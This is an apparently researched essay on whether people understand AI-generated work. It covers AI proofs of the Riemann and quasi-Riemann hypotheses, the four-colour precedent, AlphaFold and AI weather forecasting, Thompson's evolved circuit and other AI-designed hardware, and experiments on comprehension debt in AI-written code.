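The difficulty is in the first part. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version derives the hypothesis from the upper limit, but it only reduces the limit to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The guide also lists the published results that the Lean code relies on, many of which experts already understand. So the code probably contains far less mathematics that is new to everyone than its length suggests, though the new part includes the step that the whole proof depends on.

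### Why experts could unpack the quasi-Riemann proof

Number theorists had more success with another AI proof about the same function, announced six weeks earlier. It was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and it proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement does not put the zeros on the line, but it keeps them out of a strip of fixed width on the far right of the region where they could lie. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Number theorists had worked through the proof by 19 October, when the article appeared.

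Time does not explain the difference, because Alpöge's proof was still largely undigested two weeks after its release. The use of AI does not explain it either, since AI models did most of the work in both cases. If anything, the amount of human involvement would suggest the opposite result. Torres cites reporting by Quanta that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months.

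Two other differences seem more important. The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It also relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered, and both were among the people working to understand it. Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, as the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta, and hardly anyone has mastered all of that. The form of the release may also have mattered, because OpenAI published its results as papers, with Lean code for fewer than half.

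Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that whether people can read a machine's proof depends heavily on who is available to read it.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had once before faced a proof too long to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They supposed that some map needed a fifth colour and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that, for each arrangement, a four-colouring of some smaller map would extend to the whole map. The supposed map therefore needed only four colours, which is a contradiction.

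Yu and Jia recall that people at the time worried that the program might contain hidden bugs, and wondered whether a mathematical truth still meant anything if nobody could see why it held. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko developed these worries into an argument about proof itself. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as belief in a physical law rests on experiments. Tymoczko did not reject the theorem, but he concluded that anyone who accepted it had changed what they meant by a proof.

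Georges Gonthier answered the worry about bugs in 2005, when he completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. The theorem's correctness no longer depends on the original programs. Tymoczko's main point still holds, because Coq's kernel checks the proof by a computation that no one can survey.

The Riemann case goes further, however, because the unread part of Alpöge's proof contained ideas. Appel and Haken's computer repeated a kind of test that they had designed and could explain, so people understood the whole strategy and lacked only the patience to carry it out.

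### Five stages, and where proofs pile up

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay that appeared three months before Alpöge's release, offers a way to describe what was missing. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, starts from the simplest goal for the subject, which is to solve as many problems as possible, and keeps finding it inadequate. Solutions may be wrong, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so someone has to write it up. Even a readable proof does little for the field until other mathematicians absorb it into their own work and, eventually, into textbooks. He ends up with a goal that has five stages.

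| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Finding a proof | Complete |
| Verification | Establishing that it is correct | Complete within about a day |
| Exposition | Writing it up so that others can follow | Partial: an outline, a documented Lean edition and Rubinstein's unfinished guide |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians accept it and use its ideas | Just beginning |
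| Canonicalization | Finding the right proof, as opposed to the first one, and making it part of the standard theory | Still to come |

When people did all the work, progress at one stage of mathematics, such as finding a proof, usually brought progress at the others, such as checking and explaining it. Someone who struggled with a problem for years learned to explain the solution, and often trained students along the way. Mathematicians could therefore reward whoever solved a problem first and expect the later stages to follow. Tao argues that this no longer holds with AI, which speeds up the early stages far more than the late ones. Proofs will then accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and published proofs faster than the community can work them into definitive form. He calls the result "proof indigestion".

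Tao reports that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for many of them. In November Buzzard noted on Xena that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of OpenAI's October results. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so a reader could easily mistake a check of the code for a check of the paper. Torres describes a related problem with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Three researchers showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so anyone who studies the paper is learning an argument that Lean never checked. Alpöge avoided this mismatch by publishing no paper, but whoever writes a readable version of his proof will have to show that it matches the code.

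AI may speed up the later stages too. Sernau's rewrite shows that it can help with exposition, and Tao expects it to improve. But he warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. An AI-written text that makes every step look equally easy may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. He thinks digestion and canonicalization depend on a community reaching a judgement over time, which authors and their tools can encourage but not carry out alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute makes a similar assumption. Before paying its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it requires publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, 虎嗅网 reports.

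Weinreich (2026) is less confident that people will keep the later stages for themselves. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* argues for total opposition to AI in the subject. Tao had published a "digestion" of an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, to show what mathematicians could still contribute. But Weinreich points out that, as Tao disclosed, the digestion was itself a report of what an AI had told him. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and so is bound to win one game or draw both without understanding either.

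### Truth without reasons

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a derivation nobody can understand doesn't serve the purpose of a proof, even if it is correct and passes every check. In their view, proofs matter because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians do trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them could work through the proof alone. A proof can provide such reasons only if people can understand and share it.

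The opposing view is that the purpose of a proof is to establish truth, and that a formal check now does this better than any human reader. De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, and that mathematicians widely regard formal proof as the ideal of certainty. A sceptic whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can also run con-leche at home rather than rely on anyone's word. She then has her own reason to believe the theorem, which is that a reliable program accepted the proof, but she still doesn't understand why the zeros lie on the line.

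The second view seems right about whether anyone knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. People know many things through instruments they have good reason to trust, and few instruments have been tested as thoroughly as these checkers. The knowledge is also useful, so "empty" is too strong a word for the triumph. Mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone reads the proof.

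De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what the field has yet to gain. A mathematician who accepts a theorem on trust ordinarily relies on somebody who knows why it is true, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. She can ask that person when she wants to extend the result or suspects a mistake. At first, there was nobody to ask about the hardest part of this proof. Mathematicians also can't learn anything from a certificate about which ideas would work on the next problem, and that is much of what they wanted from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

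Closing that gap depends on people wanting to read the proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is optimistic. In a thought experiment described in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he imagines a library in which superintelligent AI has already written down every possible proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would still be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work, because their job is to understand things and the library would leave them plenty to understand. He admits that present conditions fall short of this. When AI companies and amateurs tried ten research problems in an early test called First Proof, the models may have solved eight, but they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Formal checking would filter out wrong proofs, but not unreadable or pointless ones.

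Weinreich doubts that reading could ever replace writing. He argues that people best understand the work they have written up themselves, and that the effort of writing builds the understanding they need for later discoveries. He also thinks few people will volunteer to check a flood of machine-made papers, a task that to him "sounds boring".

So far each of them is right about some of the proofs. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Meanwhile, proofs of lesser problems in the Erdős database have not attracted a single volunteer. Weinreich suggests that, if AI use becomes the norm, journals could change the incentives by granting co-ownership of a piece of mathematics to anyone who shows the command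 of it that people now expect of an author, even years after publication. A mathematician could then build a career on understanding proofs that she did not find.

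## Does a science that predicts without explaining still give knowledge?

In a short story in *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagines a world in which human scientists only study the discoveries of gene-altered "metahumans." Metahumans share their research directly from brain to brain, and even the most brilliant human scientists find the translations puzzling. Some have quit, while others decipher metahuman papers or take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. The narrator defends this work because it adds to human knowledge and because people may notice uses for a discovery that metahumans overlook.

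AI may produce science that nobody understands, whereas in Chiang's world somebody always does. A trained model may predict a storm's path or a protein's shape better than any theory can, although its developers cannot say how. Mathematicians can at least run a proof checker on a result they don't understand, while empirical scientists have to rely on observation and experiment, which can show that a prediction came true but not why.

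*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can work out the laws of invented worlds, gives an older example from physics of the difference between predicting and explaining. Physicists observed that mechanical systems conserve energy long before Emmy Noether's theorem showed why. The theorem shows that conservation laws follow from symmetries, and that energy is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time.

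### AlphaFold: the shape without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, can often predict it within minutes or hours. In a 2020 contest to predict newly measured structures that the organisers had withheld, its second version came close to laboratory accuracy for most of them.

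DeepMind trained the network on well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already measured. For a new protein, it takes the sequence of amino acids and the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species. These help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, since a mutation in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too. The network returns coordinates for the atoms, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, and an estimate of how far it may have misplaced one part of the protein relative to another.

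AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining how the protein folds. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein chain trying shapes at random would need longer than the age of the universe to find the right one. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so something must guide them. AlphaFold's output leaves out the intermediate shapes, the forces and the time that folding takes, so biologists can't learn from it why some proteins misfold and cause disease. It also usually gives a single shape, even for a protein that switches between several.

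### Forecasts learned from past weather

Conventional weather models solve the physical equations that govern how air moves, but GraphCast, another DeepMind network, contains no such equations. Training fitted its 36.7 million adjustable numbers to 40 years of past weather. It uses the present state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in historical records "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own".

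AI weather models still depend on physics indirectly. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that was made by using a physics-based model to combine scattered observations into a complete picture. Most AI forecasts also start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system helped to produce.

DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from global weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms, has the best record so far. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) found in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that the method behind the model produces forecasts with realistic large-scale patterns, even though it scores each location separately during training.

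The hurricane center's own scores support the company. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 2025 Atlantic season the model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the center's official forecasts up to three days ahead. The main US physics-based global model was among the least accurate on paths. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day path forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 per cent. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones. When Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

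Other AI models have done worse at forecasting storm strength. Lowry describes the European forecasting centre's AI model as "absolutely atrocious" at this, worse than a guess based on past averages. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that AI models persistently underestimate the strength of storms. Their correction cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

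A model that learns from past weather may fail when the weather does something new. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the error grew the further the weather went beyond the old record. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that these models issue a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the likely outcomes. If tomorrow's high could be anywhere from 36 to 44 degrees, the best such forecast is about 40, which will turn out too low whenever the high is close to 44.

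Newer AI weather models issue a set of forecasts rather than a single one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on heat records in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the leading European physics-based set, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected forecasts still scored worse on extreme heat overall. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI models' advantage grew as heat went further beyond the old records but shrank for wind. Both studies cover only one year, but they are good evidence that learned models can predict some unprecedented events.

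### Is opacity what blocks understanding?

A forecaster who relies on the DeepMind model has good reason to believe that a storm will probably turn north, much as doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. It seems reasonable to call her belief knowledge. It is harder to say whether she can also come to understand the storm.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model's opacity need not stop scientists from learning from it. The main obstacle, in her view, is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For example, dermatologists have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with skin cancer, so they may learn something from a network that detects the disease in photographs, even if they can't follow its arithmetic. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) summarises Sullivan as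 holding that, without such evidence, a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the phenomenon might come about.

Hurricane forecasting mostly supports this. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and DeepMind's model predicts those winds as well as the storm's path, so a forecaster can explain why a storm turns with textbook physics. Meteorologists have also learned that good forecasts of a storm's strength don't require the very fine detail they had thought necessary, because the model needs only data at a resolution of 28 kilometres. Coarse data apparently contain more information about a storm's strength than people had assumed. Nobody knows yet what that information is, and Google DeepMind calls the model's accuracy at this resolution "an open research question", so here opacity does limit what people can learn.

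AlphaFold fits Sullivan's account less well. Many experiments have confirmed the structures it predicts, so its link to real proteins is strong, but biologists still can't use it to explain folding. They lack information about the folding process, which a stronger link wouldn't necessarily provide. Making the network fully transparent might not provide it either, because AlphaFold learned from finished shapes.

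Opacity and link uncertainty are also hard to separate. Sullivan says the high-level features a model relies on matter, not its inner details, but somebody has to find out what those features are. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered a protein in a computer test to remove the chemical contacts that hold a smaller molecule in place. AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how molecules bind, still placed the small molecule in the same spot. So its correct answer for the natural protein probably came more from memorized patterns than from chemistry, and nobody could have known that from the answer alone.

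### Who tests the suggestions?

Eamon Duede, who with De Toffoli called the Riemann proof an empty triumph, is less worried about opaque models in science. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), he argues that opacity matters only when scientists treat a model's output as a claim to knowledge in its own right. If they use it only to decide where to look, their evidence for the eventual claim comes from other sources.

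Crystallographers often use AlphaFold in this way. They fire X-rays at a protein crystal and get a pattern that is hard to turn into a structure without a good first guess. AlphaFold can supply the guess, which they then check against the pattern. But DeepMind and its partners have released more than 200 million predicted structures, and laboratories have measured fewer than 300,000. Biologists therefore have to judge most predictions by AlphaFold's confidence scores and past record. When they accept one without testing it, they treat it as a claim in its own right.

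People evacuate because of a hurricane forecast before anyone can check it, so by Duede's standard, opacity should matter here. The hurricane center tested the models thoroughly before using them for operational decisions, its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service. A long record of scored forecasts seems to justify relying on a model that nobody can interpret, as long as the next storm resembles the earlier ones, which is why the tests on record-breaking weather matter so much.

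Duede's defence of opaque models works only if somebody runs the independent tests, and AI may well produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as still expensive and slow, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders. Untested hypotheses could then pile up like the unread proofs in mathematics. They would be harder to clear, because a computer can check a formal proof in minutes, while testing a hypothesis about a protein may take months in a laboratory. Weather forecasters avoid the problem because they find out within days whether they were right.

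### Producing more, understanding less

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett warn that scientists who use AI may come to believe they understand more than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* describes one form of this, in which people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. That would extend the older finding that people rate their own understanding higher when they think scientists have an explanation. Messeri and Crockett also expect scientific "monocultures", in which the methods and questions that suit AI crowd out others and leave science more vulnerable to errors.

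The public reception of AlphaFold illustrates the illusion. AlphaFold had learned to predict a protein's folded shape, but headlines in 2020 announced that AI had solved protein folding. Weather forecasters seem less at risk, since they see their errors every season and DeepMind admits that it can't fully explain its model's success. The warning about monocultures does apply to them, because all four AI systems that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested had trained on ERA5, which greatly understates the most intense storms. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) reports that ERA5's lowest pressures for seven severe cyclones were more than 40 hectopascals too high. Models that share training data may share its errors, which is a reason to keep physics-based models running alongside them.

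Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less". But their article is an argument, and these examples don't measure whether working scientists understand less than they did before AI.

### Getting laws back out

If a model has learned regularities that are unknown to scientists, researchers might be able to extract them, as Chiang's scientists do with metahuman devices. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) suggests that AI weather models may use concepts "not yet understood or discovered by humans".

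The clearest successes come from simple physics. In *SymTorch* (2026), researchers trained networks on simulated particles, then searched for short formulas that matched what the networks computed for each pair of particles. They recovered a spring force, a force between electric charges and two kinds of repulsion, all of which they already knew. *SymTorch* builds on 2020 work by Miles Cranmer and colleagues, which went further by extracting a new formula. It relates the concentration of dark matter to the mass of nearby structures in a simulated universe, though even when a formula fits, someone still has to explain why it holds.

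Sometimes a model that predicts accurately contains no law to recover. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that standard transformers, the type of network behind language models, predict accurately but "fail to internalize fundamental forces". In that study, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, a network learned to predict planetary orbits very well, but the force law the researchers extracted from it was nothing like Newton's.

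Researchers have found recognisable concepts in the weather model GraphCast, but no new laws. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a second network to rewrite GraphCast's internal numbers as about 4,000 features, only a few of which are active at any one place. One feature tracked tropical cyclones, and when they amplified it, the predicted storms grew stronger in a physically consistent way. Two others tracked Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, though GraphCast receives no sea-ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model infers the ice from the weather, but they have so far shown only a correlation.

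Gu and Last tried to improve forecasts by adjusting such features. They amplified one associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air that powers a hurricane. By choosing the best setting for each storm in hindsight, they reduced the error in the predicted pressure of seven storms by a median of 51 per cent. A forecaster would have to choose the setting from other storms, and when they did this, the median error was slightly larger than if they had left the model alone. An ordinary statistical correction, which requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings, did much better.

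The researchers recognised these features because they matched things meteorologists had already named. A new concept would be harder to spot. Gu and Last found one feature that corresponds to no known atmospheric quantity, although removing it raised the error in a standard two-day forecast by 19 per cent. Such a feature could be a discovery about the atmosphere, but this one was tied to GraphCast's internal grid. It stayed at the same grid points when they rotated the weather around the globe.

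## Do engineers understand the devices and software that AI designs?

Engineers used to know roughly why their designs worked, because they had to think of them first. Now a computer can produce a design that people build and test without knowing why it works. In hardware, an automated search may find a shape without any reasoning that engineers could later reconstruct. AI-written software is usually readable, but its developers often don't read it.

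### Why automatic search produces tangled designs

Human engineers give each part of a device its own function because they couldn't design it otherwise. Thompson (1996) points out in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* that they also have to restrict how the parts affect one another. Without those restrictions, a chip designer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. The restrictions keep designs understandable but rule out many that would work.

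An optimization program keeps any change that improves the whole device's score, and separating the parts or giving each a single function doesn't by itself raise that score. If one component disturbs its neighbour and the disturbance helps, it becomes part of the design. Tangled designs also vastly outnumber tidy ones, so a search that doesn't select for either will usually produce a tangled one.

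### A circuit with cells that seemed unconnected

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, gave the classic demonstration with a chip that software can rewire. He used a 10-by-10 corner of its 64-by-64 grid of cells. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

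Thompson used the evolutionary method that Hillis describes. He started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete wiring of the corner. A computer loaded each wiring onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the tones and scored how much its output differed between the tones. It then bred the next 50 from the better ones. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks.

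To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze as many as he could at a constant value without affecting the output. Only 32 of the 100 had to stay active. The wiring diagram showed no path from some of those 32 to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. Freezing one of them caused severe errors, even though it didn't send its own result anywhere. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The chip's makers had intended every cell to behave as an on-off switch, but the search could use any physical behaviour of the silicon.

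That made the circuit fragile. It worked within the range of about 10°C it had been exposed to during the run, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson loaded the same wiring into another part of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent and took another 100 generations to return to perfect.

A few years later, Thompson and a colleague worked out part of the explanation. The puzzling cells sit on or beside the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and they fine-tune the delays. But they never found how the circuit measures the length of a pulse. They could detect no activity in the circuit during a pulse, yet it responded according to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse ending. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up somewhere in the silicon.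 They established that the circuit returns to the same fixed state in every cycle, so it is very unlikely to fail suddenly after months of normal operation. Knowing this was probably more valuable to a user than knowing how the circuit measures pulses.

### An antenna, radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in 2006, carried antennas that look like bent paperclips and were designed by an evolutionary algorithm. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved them in a simulator that applies the standard equations of electromagnetism. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new design instead of reworking the old one by hand. Engineers could calculate how the antenna would radiate, confirm it by measurement, and predict the effect of moving any bend, but nobody seems to have published a reason why the wire bends where it does.

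In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its partners described radio-frequency chips designed with AI. These chips contain metal patterns that guide and combine high-frequency signals, and designers normally build the patterns from familiar templates. The group trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of tiny metal squares would affect a signal, which is much faster than solving the physics equations. A program then searched for patterns that met a target. The results look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, although they can outperform conventional designs. No one appears to have explained the successful patterns since. Sengupta also said that the method sometimes proposes designs that don't work, so human designers still have to correct it.

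Physicists got further with gravitational-wave detectors, which send laser light down two long arms and measure the tiny changes in length that a passing wave causes. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published dozens of computer-generated designs that, in simulation, beat the best plans for the next generation of detectors. None has been built. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that people could not make sense of the program's first outputs, which had no symmetry and looked like a mess. After simplifying the designs and studying them for months, the team found a recognisable idea in one. The program had added a kilometres-long ring in which light circulates before it reaches the sensor. This seems to apply a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. The team has explained only some of its designs.

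The detectors may have been easier to explain because they consist of lasers and mirrors, which are familiar parts with known effects. Thompson's circuit depended on quirks of one piece of silicon. The physicists also wanted to understand the principle because it could improve other detectors, whereas NASA needed only an antenna that worked.

### Comprehension debt

Software written by AI models is less alien than any of these devices. The models learned from code that people wrote, so they usually produce conventionally organized code with named functions and comments. A competent programmer could read most of it. But developers can now generate code much faster than they can read it, and many accept it without knowing how it works.

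Researchers call the result comprehension debt, or cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between how well a person or team understands a piece of software and how well they need to understand it to work on it. By this definition, a developer can understand little of a program without incurring any debt, as long as a colleague can fill in when needed.

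The term "comprehension debt" comes from technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that results later from releasing immature code to save time now. Technical debt is a property of the code, while comprehension debt depends on whether the people available to work on the code understand it. A badly organised program may cause little trouble while its author is available, but if an AI agent wrote a program last night, perhaps nobody on the team could repair it, even if it is clean, well tested and free of technical debt. Reducing technical debt can even increase comprehension debt. If a team asks an agent to tidy up an old program, the code improves, but the developers who knew the old version no longer understand the program.

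Some banks and airlines have carried comprehension debt for decades because they run programs whose authors have retired. Somebody understood that code at first, and the knowledge was lost over time. AI can write a program that nobody understands even on the day it is finished.

### What developers understand of their own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the gap with 35 participants, including students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one short program unaided, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third without attempting it. The researchers then planted errors, typically an off-by-one count or a reversed condition, in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The crossover design put every participant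 through all three conditions and rotated the tasks among them, so neither a few strong programmers nor one easy task could account for the result. The researchers first told participants that the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, so that they would not study their code unusually closely.

| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
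| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found errors that participants said they spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants took 20 per cent less time on code they had written themselves than on AI-assisted code, and found 11 per cent more of the errors in it (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). They still did much better on the AI-assisted code than on code they had never seen, so prompting a model and checking its answers builds some understanding. The difference between self-written and AI-assisted code is the less certain of the two, because it only just reached statistical significance once the analysis allowed for task and experience.

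Using AI saved time overall. Participants finished programming in about 14 and a half minutes with the chatbot and almost 25 without it, and they lost only half a minute of that gain in the later search. But they also missed more errors when they had used the chatbot. One participant admitted submitting the code as soon as the tests passed ("That's a problem for my future self"), and Oertel and colleagues found no sign that participants had used the time saved to test their programs more thoroughly.

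The experiment probably provides little evidence about large systems, because each task required only a single method, a short, self-contained block of code. The chatbot ran a small model on a local computer, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in trials it failed one of the tasks on all ten first attempts. Participants had to fix its mistakes, which may have taught them how the code worked. With a stronger model, they would have had less to do and might have learned less, though its code might also have been closer to what they expected. Since people found most of the errors in their own code by remembering what they had written, some of the advantage may fade within weeks.

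A second experiment used an agent that edits the code directly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game like noughts and crosses. Half used the agent, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they were much worse at recognising their own code afterwards. When shown two equivalent snippets, they picked the one from their program 59 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, while the chatbot group did so 96 per cent of the time. The agent's users also scored lower when asked what a piece of their code was for, at 63 per cent compared with 86 per cent.

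Both groups scored about 75 per cent on questions about what a given change to the code would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour. In a final task, everyone had to add features without the agent, and again neither group did significantly better. The agent's users started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A low quiz score therefore doesn't prove that someone can't maintain a program, at least a small one.

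Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether using AI changes how much developers learn, which affects how well they will understand future code. They had 52 developers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, half of the developers using an AI assistant, and then quizzed them all on the library. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group about two-thirds. The biggest gap was in debugging, the skill people most need to catch an AI model's mistakes. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

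Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Developers who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. These groups had only two to seven members each, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to them, so more diligent developers may have chosen to ask better questions. In Balepur's experiment, students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that reviewing code teaches people less than writing it.

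### What practitioners report

Reports from working developers are consistent with the experiments but less precise. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93 per cent said that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't later explain. These figures count developers rather than pieces of code, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. The researchers also observed and interviewed 14 developers, and found that seniority didn't determine who understood the code. Developers understood code they had written themselves and code that followed their team's shared conventions. If that holds more widely, teams could limit their comprehension debt by making agents follow those conventions.

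Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learn less deeply with AI than they did by reading documentation and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something and now asked only about project conventions, business rules and the overall architecture, which are the questions a model is least able to answer from the code alone. The implementation questions they stopped asking had also helped spread knowledge of a program through a team.

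Senior practitioners seem more concerned with understanding AI-built software well enough than with understanding all of it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. One compared AI to "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. The study treats comprehensibility as one of eight things that affect whether an organisation can trust software built with AI. How much comprehensibility an organisation needs depends on how much authority it gives the AI and how else it checks the results.

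### Can a proof replace reading the code?

The main reply to these concerns is that developers needn't read code if a machine can prove that it behaves properly. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that automatic verification becomes necessary because people can't review everything AI produces. Until recently, formally verifying software was too laborious for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

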